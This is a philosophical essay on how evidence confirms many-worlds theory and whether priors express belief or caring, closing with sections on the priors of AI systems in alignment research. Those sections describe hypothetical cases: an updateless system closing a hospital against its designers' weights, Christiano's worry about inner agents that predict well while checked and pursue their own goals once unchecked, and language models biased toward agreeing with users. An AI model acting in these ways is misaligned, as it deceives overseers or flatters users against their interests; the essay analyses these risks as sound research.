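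He might reason that if the many-worlds theory is true, somebody is certain to see green. Seeing green would then multiply his credence in that theory by 1 and his credence in the other by 0.5, so his new credence in many worlds would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. By the same reasoning, seeing red would also raise it to 1/3. After ten flashes he would be more than 99 per cent sure of many worlds, whatever colours he had seen. Greaves calls this rule Naive Conditionalization and thinks its results are absurd enough to refute it.

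Her own rule, Extended Conditionalization, multiplies the credence in a theory by the chance or branch weight the theory gives each result. She calls the products quasi-credences because they combine belief about theories with caring about branches.

| Theory and result | Credence in theory | Chance or branch weight | Quasi-credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds, green | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Many worlds, red | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
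| One world, green | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| One world, red | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Jonas then conditions as usual. Seeing green raises his credence in many worlds to 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31, and seeing red lowers it to 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05. If he sees nine greens and one red in ten flashes, his credence rises to about 0.91. If he sees five of each, it falls to about 0.0015. He would get the same numbers if the 0.9 were an ordinary chance.

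Greaves defends the rule by asking what Jonas should plan, before the flash, for people who see green to believe. He must plan the same belief for all of them, since they can't tell which theory is true. Suppose that a belief costs the square of its distance from the truth. If people who see green give many worlds a credence of q, the weighted cost is

0.18(1 − q)² + 0.40q²,

which is lowest when q is 0.18/0.58, the figure her rule gives. This is a simple case of an argument she developed with Wallace. She also argues that if Jonas planned to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knew his plan could offer him a series of bets, each of which he would consider fair, that would together lose him money in every branch.

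The same sum shows how much his conclusions about physics depend on how much he cares about each successor. If he gave each of his two many-worlds successors full weight, the 0.18 would become 0.2 and the best q would be 1/3, the naive answer. If he gave each of them half weight, the 0.18 would become 0.1, the best q would be 0.2, and he would learn nothing from the flash. Greaves thinks that rationality requires the Born weights. Anyone who treats the weights as a free choice has to accept that two people with the same starting credences can see the same flash and rightly disagree about what it confirms.

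In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) developed a general version that doesn't presuppose quantum mechanics or any other branching theory. Greaves said in a talk, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*, that they had built on the work of Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti had shown that someone who thinks the order of results doesn't matter will bet as if each result had a fixed but unknown chance, and will learn about that chance from the frequencies. For example, if Jonas starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, nine greens in ten flashes bring his estimate for green to 10/12, or 0.83. The calculation is the same whether he is estimating a chance or a branch weight, so frequencies can count for or against both sorts of theory.

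### Doubts about the rule

Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, is more sympathetic to the naive rule. In his variant of Beauty's case, a coin decides whether she wakes on one day, picked at random from five, or on all five. She wakes and learns it is Thursday. Waking on Thursday was certain if she wakes on all five days and had a 1/5 chance otherwise, so many people would say the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of five wakings. If the five wakings are replaced with five branches of equal weight, the same reasoning favours branching by 5 to 1, whereas Greaves's rule gives Thursday a weight of 1/5 on both hypotheses and favours neither. Price suspects that the naive rule is right and that the problem lies with many-worlds theory, which any result would confirm.

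Albert objected that caring by Born weight is only one option. He imagined an agent who cares more about fatter successors. If two branches have equal Born weights and the agent weighs 90 kilograms in one and 60 in the other, he gives them 3/5 and 2/5 of his care. When asked why fatness wasn't simply part of the payoff, Albert answered that without branching, the agent has no preference between certainly being fat and certainly being thin. Fatness therefore affects how much he cares about each successor, but it isn't something he wants.

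Wallace's premise of diachronic consistency excludes such a man. Each of his successors would be indifferent to an offer to slim down, but he would care whether they accepted, because slimming would change how much weight he gives them. This is a defect if one accepts the premise, but the bookmaker can't expose it, because the bookmaker's argument requires only that Jonas condition whatever weights he bets by. Suppose Jonas weights each successor by Born weight times fatness, and a machine will make his red successor nine times as heavy as his green one. He then cares equally about the two branches, since 0.1 · 9 equals 0.9 · 1, and a green flash leaves his credence in many worlds at 0.2. Whether the flash counts as evidence would therefore depend on how fat his successors are. As Price complains, Greaves's account of evidence depends on having already shown which weights should guide choice.

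In *One World Versus Many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) used toy multiverses to argue that branches could have weights that are irrelevant to both choice and evidence. For example, a programmer might give her simulated people a button. Each time they press it, she replaces their world with two copies, one showing a 0 and the other a 1. She also labels every 0 with 0.9 and every 1 with 0.1, but the labels have no effect. After ten presses there are 1,024 copies. In ten of them, the inhabitants have seen nine 0s, and by Greaves's rule their evidence favours the labelled weights over equal ones by about 40 to 1. In 252 others, they have seen five 0s, and their evidence favours equal weights by about 165 to 1. Both groups have applied the rule correctly, but it is hard to see what either has discovered.

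Defenders can answer that Born weights are more than labels, since amplitudes determine how branches form and how much they interfere. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) argues that evidence poses a special problem only if one has already conceded that branch weights are not chances. If they are chances, Greaves and Myrvold's analysis applies to them as it would in any other theory. But Jonas could then treat the 0.9 as a chance, and the flash would count as evidence for that reason rather than because of a caring measure. The same is true of Baxter's proposal to add the Born rule as a postulate.

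*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (Adlam 2015) argues that no experimental result could support many-worlds theory over a rival that also allows that result. If many-worlds theory is true, Jonas learns only which branch he is in when he sees a green flash. Learning where you are within a world, Adlam says, should not change your opinion about which world it is. She warns that rules which allow this can greatly increase credences. Suppose you give a credence of 0.001 to the hypothesis that someone is repeatedly duplicating you, and you count every copy equally. By the time the hypothesis implies that there are 1,024 copies, your credence has risen to about 0.51, though you have observed nothing.

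Adlam thinks Greaves's rule has the same fault unless a person's successors somehow count as distinct people before they branch. It is not obvious that the rule has this fault, because the weights within a theory always sum to 1. In the table, the two many-worlds rows add up to 0.2, Jonas's credence before the lamp flashed, and further branching would only divide that 0.2 more finely.

Adlam's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that decision theory shows how it is rational to act, while a scientist wants to know what is true. If the many-worlds theory is true, Jonas has successors who see five greens and five reds, follow the rule and become almost certain that the theory is false. Their belief is false even if, as Greaves could reply, they have a total weight of only about 0.0015 and the rule gives good beliefs on the branches Jonas cares about most. Adlam thinks even the successors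 who reach the right theory are merely lucky, because every record occurs and nothing in the theory singles out theirs.

Papineau replied to worries like this that people who believe in only one world are no better off. They too rely on chances without being able to say why, and must accept as basic that one should bet by them. Adlam thinks the two cases still differ, because guiding belief is part of what we mean by a chance, whereas an amplitude is a physical quantity with a different role in the theory. People who want amplitudes to guide belief therefore need to argue that they should.

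Schwarz agrees that physicists could not test claims about the quantum state without some link between branch weight and credence. He rejects both the attempts to derive this link from rational choice and the proposal to accept it as a basic norm. He suggests instead that branch weights might be like Humean chances, which summarise patterns in what happens. *A Challenge for Humean Everettians* (Franklin 2024) criticises Isaac Wilhelm's recent theory of this type, which ties chances to the pattern of results along each branch. On this theory, two people who are exactly alike today would need different credences if the results along their branches differed, and neither could tell which credence to adopt.

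Greaves reports an objection from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked how the amount someone cared about a branch yesterday could be relevant to what its inhabitants should believe today. For experiments that took place before we were born, the people whose caring is supposed to matter are imaginary. Greaves answers that people who haven't yet seen a result, like Dora's successors when they wake, can have ordinary credences about which branch they are in. She thinks these should match the Born weights for much the same reasons as before. The argument from caring then serves as a check that the earlier plan and the later belief agree. This answer is reasonable, but it still relies on credence.

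### Which theory is true

Of the two numbers Jonas multiplied, the 0.9 divides his concern between people who will both exist if the many-worlds theory is true, while the 0.2 is about whether the theory is true. If it is false, there will be only one of him. Greaves treats the 0.2 as an ordinary credence and remarks that no rational person is ever certain of a physical theory.

Someone who accepts Tegmark's multiverse can try to treat the 0.2 as a measure of caring too. Worlds that obey each theory exist there, so an updateless Jonas could give 0.2 of his care to the branching worlds and 0.8 to the others. If he sees green, he bets using the weights of the places where that bet occurs, 0.18 and 0.40. He behaves exactly as if the flash had supported many worlds, but he hasn't changed his mind about anything, because he was certain all along that both kinds of world existed.

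Probability can't be treated as a measure of caring when the question is whether Tegmark is right. If he is wrong, most of those worlds don't exist. Benya thought Garrabrant was probably right about existence, but made plans in case he was wrong. That "probably" doesn't describe how anyone divides their concern between worlds that both exist.

B is uncertain in a similar way. When A asks whether B cares more about their own world or the Game of Life creatures' world, B doesn't know, because B isn't sure which is simpler. On any given machine, each world has a shortest program, and which of the two is shorter is a mathematical fact. If B is 70 per cent confident that the creatures' world is simpler, the 70 per cent can't be how much B cares about the worlds where that is true, because it is true either in every world or in none. B therefore needs a credence about mathematics to work out how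 much B cares about each world.

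## Whether a measure of caring can be mistaken

An agent can be wrong about which of two worlds is simpler, because that is a mathematical question. It is harder to see how the agent could be wrong to care more about the simpler one. If nobody's starting weights can be wrong, people with absurd expectations may just have unusual values rather than be mistaken.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi would not treat this as a matter of taste, like the friend's preference in ice cream. He has looked in many rooms without finding Bigfoot, has read about other people not finding him either, and knows roughly which animals live where.

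Seeing twenty empty rooms in a row is strong evidence against a friend who thinks every room has an even chance of containing Bigfoot, since the odds of that would be about one in a million. But it is no evidence against a friend who expects every room to be empty except this one, today. His hypothesis fits everything anyone has seen so far, as do the laws under which the sun stops rising on a certain date. A simplicity prior would give his hypothesis less weight from the start, unless someone chooses a universal Turing machine with Bigfoot built in. But if the weights measure caring, the friend can say that he cares equally about worlds with and without Bigfoot in the room, and it is unclear what Matolcsi could reply.

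### Caring only about the good worlds

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* pointed out that if probability measures how much we care about each possible world, a creationist and a rational atheist seem to differ only in taste, since some possible worlds contain a god. The commenter thought a world with a god sounded more pleasant than the one science describes, which might kill you at any time, and asked why we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything works out.

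Dai answered that thinking something doesn't make it so. The commenter presumably also cares about worlds that go badly, and wants to improve them. Dai compared the proposal to giving every outcome infinite utility. Someone who did that could never be disappointed, but would no longer pursue anything they had wanted before.

The commenter then asked why anyone should spend effort on difficult worlds when infinitely many go well by default. The updateless sum suggests an answer that Dai didn't give. If a world goes well whatever the agent does, it adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. Suppose Mia gives 99 per cent of her care to worlds like that and divides the other 1 per cent as most people would. She will still lock her door and look before crossing the road, just as she would without the wishful prior.

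Wishful weights change behaviour only if they favour worlds where some action has unusually good results. The commenter mentioned worlds where people are rewarded for covering their skin in red paint. A more ordinary example is a lottery ticket with a one-in-100-million chance of winning ten million dollars, which has an expected value of ten cents. Someone who gave half their care to worlds where the ticket wins, and valued every dollar equally, would pay up to five million dollars for it.

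Somebody asked Garrabrant why he had never walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. Another forum member explained that Garrabrant's view allows for a gambler who thinks everything he normally cares about becomes unimportant if he loses. That gambler therefore plans as though he will win, but he still loses in the same worlds as anyone else.

Dai used the lottery as a test. Suppose a conclusive argument convinces you that all possible worlds are real, and you have to decide which to care about more. Dai suggested that if you would go on much as before, rather than put all your money into lottery tickets, you already care more about simple worlds.

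The commenter thought this was a good point, but had another reason not to play the lottery. Wishing had never worked before, which seemed to be evidence of not living in a world where wishing works. But these failures rule out only worlds where wishing has already worked, so it could still start working tomorrow, just as Bigfoot could still be in the next room when every room searched so far has been empty.

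Dai's test is also less conclusive than it looks. Someone might refuse to buy tickets out of habit or because they suspected a flaw in the argument. They would also refuse if they still believed in a single orderly world, and we can't tell from their choices which reason they had. The commenter had asked for a reason to think that a person who spent everything on tickets would be making a mistake, and the test doesn't give one, even if it does show how most people care.

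Dai identified two kinds of mistake. The first is ordinary wishful thinking, which he thought comes from miscalculating what our own priors imply, not from having an unusual prior. In his view, we miscalculate because our brains reward us for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning. The second is misjudging our own values. Dai said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and could find out only by listening to arguments. Another commenter objected that a rational agent would never ask other people to modify its goals. Nesov answered that arguments needn't modify them. You can have an algorithm without knowing what it will output, and a proof can help you find out without changing the algorithm.

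Reflection might show someone that they had misjudged what they care about. If a man told Matolcsi that only worlds with a teapot in the asteroid belt mattered, Matolcsi would advise him to think more about philosophy, meditate, or play with a toddler and ask himself whether the teapot changed how much that mattered. If the man still held his view afterwards, Matolcsi would have no further argument.

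### Terminal and instrumental beliefs

In 2014 Garrabrant tried to explain how someone could have a wrong belief if probabilities measure caring. He started from the distinction between terminal values, which are things we want for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things we want because we think they will help us get something else. An instrumental value can rest on a factual error, as when a sick person wants a medicine that doesn't work.

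Garrabrant divided beliefs in the same way. A terminal belief is extra weight an agent gives to some worlds for its own sake. An instrumental belief is one the agent holds because it seems to follow from a terminal belief, and it is wrong if it doesn't.

In Garrabrant's example, a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but you don't know this and assign heads a probability of 50 per cent. You have a terminal belief in some form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, so you expect this coin to behave as other coins have. Your 50 per cent is a mistake because you overlooked that he chose the coin for a thought experiment, but your terminal belief in Occam's razor can't be mistaken.

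On this account, some disagreements can be resolved by sharing evidence. Suppose Noah has seen a coin land heads nine times in ten tosses. To get his weight for heads on the next toss, he adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, which gives 10/12. Pavel uses the same rule but has seen no tosses, so he gets 1/2. Once Noah shows him the results, they agree. If Pavel still said 1/2 because he felt tails was due, Noah could point out that Pavel's own rule gives 10/12.

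Olga has seen the same ten tosses, but she adds one to the number of tails instead, so she gives heads only 2/12. Her rule comes from different starting weights on whole sequences. For two tosses, Noah gives 1/3 each to heads-heads and tails-tails and 1/6 to each mixed sequence, while Olga gives 1/3 to each mixed sequence and 1/6 to each of the others. Their probabilities move further apart with more evidence, and after 99 heads in 100 tosses, Noah gives heads 98 per cent and Olga 2 per cent.

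Neither has miscalculated, so by Garrabrant's definition neither is wrong. If there is only one world, Noah can at least say that Olga's forecasts have been very inaccurate. If all the sequences exist, Olga can answer that she bet for the sake of worlds where tails came up, and that her counterparts there won.

Garrabrant's definition also excludes inaccuracy, though it covers faulty reasoning. If you had no way of knowing that his coin was special, your 50 per cent would follow from your starting weights and everything you had seen. We would normally call that estimate reasonable but inaccurate.

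Faulty reasoning may still account for most absurd beliefs. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that the friend might think every question with two possible answers has even odds. If so, he should give a 50 per cent chance each to Bigfoot, a unicorn and his aunt being the room's only occupant. These chances add up to 150 per cent, although at most one of the three can be true. A creationist who trusts a method of dating rocks until it gives an unwelcome answer has probably reasoned badly too, but one who has always cared most about worlds created with the fossils already in the ground has not necessarily done so.

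In the comments on Benya's post, kokotajlod worried that this would mean some experiments could not settle anything. He imagined a society split between two simplicity priors that lead people to expect different results from a huge particle collider. After the experiment, the people who expected the wrong result can say that they must live in a more complicated world, and that they had never predicted otherwise. They will change their plans, but they needn't admit that their prior was mistaken.

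He also suspected that Garrabrant didn't really value simplicity and only wished he did, because that would rescue an elegant theory. If Nesov is right that people can be ignorant of their own preferences, this would be a mistake about a caring measure, but only about what Garrabrant values, not about which worlds matter.

### The evolutionary objection

Slepnev asked where a preference for simple worlds could have come from and, if it evolved, whether our monkey, fish or bacterial ancestors already had it. Not every mind must have this preference, because one can build an updateless agent with any caring measure. And natural selection fits creatures to the environment they actually live in, not to a mixture of all possible ones.

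Garrabrant replied that in worlds where thinking in terms of simplicity works, evolution produces minds that think that way. Even bacteria, he said, depend on chemistry staying the same. Nesov similarly suggested under Benya's post that evolution has probably eliminated creatures that expect things to happen because they have never happened before. An animal that followed Olga's rule would look for water wherever it had never found any. But Nesov acknowledged that this reasoning was circular, because he was using his own preference for simplicity when he chose this explanation over one in which magic had produced the same minds in a strange world.

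Slepnev wasn't satisfied, and compared evolution to a learning process that has already absorbed a great deal about our world. Even if that process began with a simplicity prior, a mind that starts with its results is more efficient than one that has to learn everything again. This suggests that we would have inherited a concern for worlds like ours rather than for simple worlds in general.

Garrabrant thought this made no difference. He can only affect worlds that contain him, so he would act the same way if he cared only about those worlds. Slepnev pointed out that the dialogue compares two worlds without Garrabrant in them. Garrabrant answered that his preferences about those two worlds don't affect his decisions, so they put him at no evolutionary disadvantage.

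This explains how the preference could survive, but not why anybody has it. A preference for dramatic worlds would survive equally well if it never affected a decision. And an updateless agent's concern for worlds its observations rule out does sometimes affect its decisions. It leads the agent to pay Omega 100 dollars when the coin lands tails. Garrabrant could reply that our ancestors rarely met reliable predictors.

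A more plausible explanation, from another commenter, is that simple models are easier to remember and reason with, so creatures that preferred them had an advantage, and humans have extended this preference to abstract subjects like the laws of physics. Monkeys care about their surroundings and would behave no differently if the underlying rules took millions of bits to describe. This origin doesn't make the preference a mistake, since many of our values have unflattering origins, but it gives us no reason to think that people in simple worlds matter more.

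### Weights that observation has already shaped

Matolcsi called it cheating to care only about simple worlds from the start, because the success of physics had already made simplicity attractive. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he argues that people should start with a wider range of concerns and let their observations guide them.

Matolcsi illustrates this with a voice from a burning bush. The speaker says that he is God and that this is the most just and merciful world. The world is fairly orderly, because justice requires some order, but also full of spirits and miracles. The speaker also has a great explanation of why there is evil. Matolcsi asks whether you would walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

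Suppose you give 0.1 per cent of your care to simple worlds and 0.1 per cent to worlds like the one the voice describes. You would hear the voice in a tenth of the second group, weighted by care, but in only a billionth of the first, where it would be a prank or a hallucination. Once you hear it, the second group should, other things being equal, count for 100 million times as much as the first when you decide what to do next. But if you had given the second group no care, it would still count for nothing, whatever the voice said.

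A reader asked what Matolcsi could mean by "updating" if he had given up probabilities. He answered that he meant only following the part of his updateless policy that applies to what he has seen, so his weights never change.

If a simplicity prior already reflects the success of physics, someone who then updates on that success may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a person starts with equal weights on simple and dramatic worlds, and their observations favour simple ones by 100 to 1. If they adopt this ratio as their prior and then apply the same observations again, they get 10,000 to 1. This is a serious problem for a prior meant to precede all observation, as in Dai's argument from arbitrariness. It is less serious for Garrabrant, who can say that he came to love simplicity through physics, as someone can come to love the sea by living near it. Matolcsi's own concerns have a similar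 history, since he learned about drama, beauty and justice by living in this world.

Starting with a wider range of concerns also gives religious worlds some weight. Matolcsi begins with the fifth of his influence that he provisionally assigned to unusual worlds. He divides it by 100, because God would have to make the world look governed by simple physics and still send a few prophets. He then divides it by 5, because most religions teach little about the distant future he hopes to influence, and by 3, because they leave out many of the things he cares about most. This leaves about 1 in 10,000. If pressed for a probability that Jesus rose from the dead, he would say 1 in 20,000 as the least misleading answer. He accepts that people with different values could give religion more weight, and warns against calling them crazy. To that extent, he agrees with the commenter who thought the creationist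 and the atheist might differ only in taste.

Matolcsi can still give Bigfoot very little weight, because he cares less about collections of worlds with narrower and weirder definitions, and "worlds where Bigfoot is in the next room right now" is both. But he says that what counts as weird is up to him, and that this is no worse than having to choose his own morality. He began by saying that his friend's 50 per cent must be wrong in some important sense, but if the friend has reasoned correctly from his own weights, Matolcsi's account implies only that they disagree about what is weird.

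## The prior of an AI system as part of its values

Matolcsi and his friend can live with a disagreement about which worlds are weird. The same disagreement is more serious between people and a powerful AI system that acts for them. Researchers in AI alignment try to make such systems pursue what people want, and they often describe this as the problem of giving a system the right utility function. An updateless system also needs the right prior:

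1. An updateless system never revises its prior.
2. Its prior determines how much it will give up in one world for a gain in another.
3. Two systems with the same utility function and different priors can therefore follow different policies, however much evidence they share.
4. So people who want a system to act as they would wish have to get both right.

Someone who thinks a prior expresses belief can accept every step of the argument and will say that a system with a bad prior has bad beliefs. If a prior measures caring, two systems with different priors want different things. The right prior to give a system is presumably the most accurate or most reasonable one if priors are beliefs, but if they measure caring, it is the one that matches how much the system's users care about each world.

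### When evidence does not correct the prior

A bad prior can do lasting harm when a system's actions in one world affect what happens in another, as they do in Omega's game. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward an agent for what its policy prescribes on Earth.

In a simplified version, an AI system runs a hospital on Earth that will save 10 lives if it stays open. The lizards can predict the system and will save 1,000 lives in their own world if its policy is to close the hospital. Suppose two such systems value every life equally, but one gives Lizard World a prior weight of 0.001 and the other 0.05.

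| Prior weight of Lizard World | Keep the hospital open | Close it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 · 10 = 9.99 | 0.001 · 1,000 = 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 · 10 = 9.5 | 0.05 · 1,000 = 50 |

The second system closes the hospital, even though it can see that it is on Earth. The two policies are equally good when the weight is 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. If the lizards ignored what happened on Earth, closing the hospital would save nobody, and both systems would keep it open.

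If the designers also give Lizard World a weight of 0.05, the second system is doing what they want. If they give it a weight of 0.001, then by their standards the system's choice loses 8.99 lives, even though it has the same utility function as they do.

Demski thinks that worlds like this are hard to keep out of a prior. A system needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and broad priors such as simplicity weighting give some weight to many strange worlds. As one remedy, he considers a system that eventually updates on everything it observes. He illustrates this with a version of Omega's game in which Omega comes back every week, always referring to the same coin toss. After a hundred weeks, an updateless agent has paid 10,000 dollars for the sake of a world where the coin fell the other way. It will keep paying forever, whereas an agent that eventually updates will stop.

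An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that this agent ignores a good reason to pay and would have a motive to make itself updateless. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as the prior. He also knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own way of deciding if they could change it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when such agents preserve their properties over time.

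### Puppies and rainbows

An updateless system can also fail to act on what it learns about people's values. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski supposes that the designers of a superintelligent system have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, that people want the universe full of puppies or that they want it full of rainbows. The designers give each possibility a weight of 1/2, and the system can find out which is right within three seconds of starting up. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 to people who want rainbows. A universe of puppies is worth only 90 to people who want puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Neither group values what the other wants.

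| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Make rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in each world want | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't want | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the system does best by finding out what people want and providing it, which is worth 1/2 · 100 + 1/2 · 90 = 95. In the last column, preferences are nosy, so people who want rainbows want them just as much in the world where everyone else wants puppies. Making rainbows everywhere is then worth 1/2 · (100 + 100) = 100, while making what people want is still worth 95. The updateless system therefore makes rainbows everywhere, even where it can see that people want puppies.

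Preferences like these needn't be strange. B's concern for the creatures in the Game of Life is an example. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't want to solve the problem by giving such preferences a probability of zero.

But in his example they have to be very nosy. If people care about the other world a fraction k as much as their own, making rainbows everywhere is worth 50 · (1 + k), which exceeds 95 only if k is above 0.9. The threshold falls as the gap in value between rainbows and puppies grows. If puppies were worth only 50, making what people want would be worth 75, and k would only have to exceed 0.5.

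One commenter thought that making rainbows everywhere was the right answer. If people would want the same thing in both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the two halves describe our preferences. If they are instead our credences about values we have but don't yet know, he thought the system should learn those values and act on them. The commenter asked whether nosy preferences remove this distinction. Demski conceded that the usual expected-value argument for learning assumes that preferences aren't nosy. He still thought that we should choose an option we know to be better by our true values, whatever they turn out to be.

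Demski's conclusion doesn't quite follow from the numbers. If we want puppies, learning gives us 90 and rainbows everywhere give us nothing. But if we want rainbows, learning gives us 100 and rainbows everywhere give us 200. Learning avoids the worst result but isn't better in both cases, so Demski needs a further reason to care about the worst result, perhaps one like Fiona's concern for whichever world is worse off.

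Another commenter suggested changing the system's instructions so that it tries to match the preferences it observes locally rather than get the right result everywhere. This solves the problem if our values are also local, but if they are nosy, the system will pursue something other than what we want.

Another commenter asked Demski whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. He replied that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities, and that in updateless decision theory "probabilities feel more like a 'caring measure'". This reply seems to support the first commenter's position more than Demski's. Demski had already agreed that the system should make rainbows if the two halves describe what we prefer.

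Demski's own solution treats the choice as a bargain between the two hypotheses about human values. The starting point is what an updating system would do. The system picks the policy that maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that starting point, so it can't sacrifice one hypothesis entirely to the other. In the nosy example, the starting point is worth 100 if people want rainbows and 90 if they want puppies. No policy raises one figure without lowering the other, so the system can keep to the starting point and give people what they want. The chosen policy still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights come from the bargain and not from the original prior. The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because no policy can then benefit both.

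### Paying for values one might have had

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related difficulty by asking how an updateless agent could know what it cared about if it chose its policy from a standpoint where it didn't yet know who or where it was.

In his example, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. You live in L and want only paperclips. Someone who wants only lollipops tells you that, before learning which world this was, they committed to giving all their resources to paperclip-lovers in P if paperclip-lovers in L would do the same for them. They now ask for your resources. Suppose one person's resources can make ten of the easy item or one of the hard item. Giving yours away means one fewer paperclip in L and ten more in P, so an updateless agent does it if P has more than 1/11 of the combined prior weight of the two worlds.

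Ngo thought this was basically equivalent to giving up resources for the sake of worlds where you would have cared about something easier to make, and he found that acceptable. But the paperclip-lover receives paperclips in return, whereas an agent that goes back to a time before it had any values might give up paperclips here so that a version of itself elsewhere can have lollipops. That agent gains only if it cares about satisfying whatever values it might have had.

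Ngo did not think one should accept every such offer. He said it would be "nuts" to agree if somebody who wanted to maximise pain asked for all your resources because pain is easier to create than pleasure in this world. The person he was talking to replied that an agent that simply maximises expected value has to accept whenever its prior gives enough weight to worlds that favour accepting. Adjusting the prior to avoid this would only hide the problem among the agent's beliefs. Someone who holds the caring reading can make the adjustment openly, by caring very little about worlds where they would have loved pain, though it seems just as natural to say that satisfying a love of pain has no value.

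### Whose prior to use

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, suggests that a system should learn its user's prior. The system needs another prior to start learning with, and she would base that one on an intuitively appealing measure of simplicity. She expects different reasonable measures to lead to similar results. She doesn't think there is a single correct prior. Agents tend to do well in the kinds of worlds their prior gives more weight to, and no prior does best in every world.

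The system can't learn a user's prior from choices alone, because these reveal only the product of weights and utilities. It must also update on what it learns about that prior. In a dialogue at the end of his 2024 post, Demski supposes that designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, one of which is bad enough to cause a catastrophe by the standards of the other. A system that permanently gave half its weight to each could cause the catastrophe even after finding out which candidate was right. Demski's critic, who has defended updatelessness throughout, agrees that the system should update on this finding. Demski then points out that people are in the same position, since we aren't sure what our own prior is or ought to be.

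Demski's earlier proposal, *Policy Alignment* (2018), avoids separating the prior from the utilities. The system takes the action with the highest expected utility by the human's own probabilities and utilities. This choice depends only on how the two combine, so any rotation that preserves the human's preferences also preserves the system's choice.

Demski compares this with a system that has the human's utility function but its own beliefs. Suppose Omega plays its game using a digit of pi instead of a coin. The system knows a million digits and its owner only a hundred. The system already knows it has lost, so it won't pay, although its owner gives both results equal weight and would want it to. In another case, the system is convinced a plan will go well, people are convinced it will be a disaster, and there is no time to settle the disagreement. The system that uses its own beliefs carries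 out the plan, whereas a policy-aligned system doesn't.

Christiano worried more about what a poor prior might contain. In 2020 he imagined a programming language so inefficient that every character has to appear ten times. A program of 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. But if an interpreter for a better language is 300 characters long, writing it out takes 3,000, and the original program can follow in its usual 1,000, for a total of 4,000. The shortest description of the world therefore starts by switching to a better prior. Christiano feared that the simplest programs with good priors would be agents with goals of their own. Such an agent might predict well while people could check its predictions, then pursue its own goals once they couldn't. He thought that training a neural network also amounts to using a poor prior, so the danger might arise in practice too.

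Christiano's preferred solution is to give the system a prior so good that no program inside it could do better. He judges a prior against the one people would really endorse, so he too relies on a human standard, although he has no direct way of writing it down.

People also have different priors from one another. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers a system that serves several people and never misses a chance to make one better off without making another worse off. Suppose Quinn and Rosa start with equal priority, and that Quinn's prior gave a weight of 0.8 to what the system has since observed, while Rosa's gave it 0.2. In the sum that the system maximizes, each person's term is their starting priority, times the weight their prior gave to the observation, times their expected utility after conditioning on it. The system should therefore judge its actions for each person by that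 person's own updated beliefs, and now give Quinn four times as much priority as Rosa.

*Servant of Many Masters* describes such an arrangement as implicitly settling bets between the people involved. If priors are beliefs, Rosa has lost a bet. If they measure how much she cares about different worlds, she has traded influence in this world for influence in worlds she cared about more, which is a better deal for her if those worlds exist.

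### Letting the system correct us

Using a human prior seems perverse if the system knows more than we do. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* imagined an AI system that has worked out the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how. He thought it should buy its owner the ticket, even if the owner doesn't know what it has worked out and would rather it didn't. Demski replied that an owner who considers the system reliable about lotteries will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and that an owner with good reason to think it deluded shouldn't want it to buy them. The commenter still thought that Demski's proposal neglects a real difference, since new information should change only the probabilities.

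Some of present AI systems' expectations do look like plain errors. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that training leaves language models with a prior that confuses satisfying users with agreeing with them. In one experiment, a model has to maximise a satisfaction score by either agreeing with a user or correcting them, and it can see which choices have earned rewards so far. The instructions don't favour agreement, so any bias towards it must come from the model. Whether agreement earns a reward is a question of fact, and a model that gets it wrong needs correcting, whatever one thinks about priors over whole worlds.

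*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it makes sense to rely on a system's beliefs. If a person and a system have the same utilities, she should let it make every decision for her only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the system expects a quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t.

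In one example, a person considers two possibilities equally likely. If the first is true, the AI system gives it a credence of 0.8, and if the second is true, the system gives it a credence of 0.9. She can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Choosing for herself is worth 0 on average, while letting the system choose is worth 1, because it always picks the right side. For a narrower range of decisions, she can reasonably delegate without trusting the system completely.

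However, she judges all this by her own probabilities. A person who lets a better-informed system correct her has first judged for herself that it is better informed. Demski told the commenter much the same thing about the lottery. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also measure how well an AI agent does by averaging over its designer's uncertainty, although many researchers treat the prior as the agent's own. Using the designer's uncertainty seems right if the agent's prior is one of the things being examined, since the system that closed the hospital did very well by its own prior.

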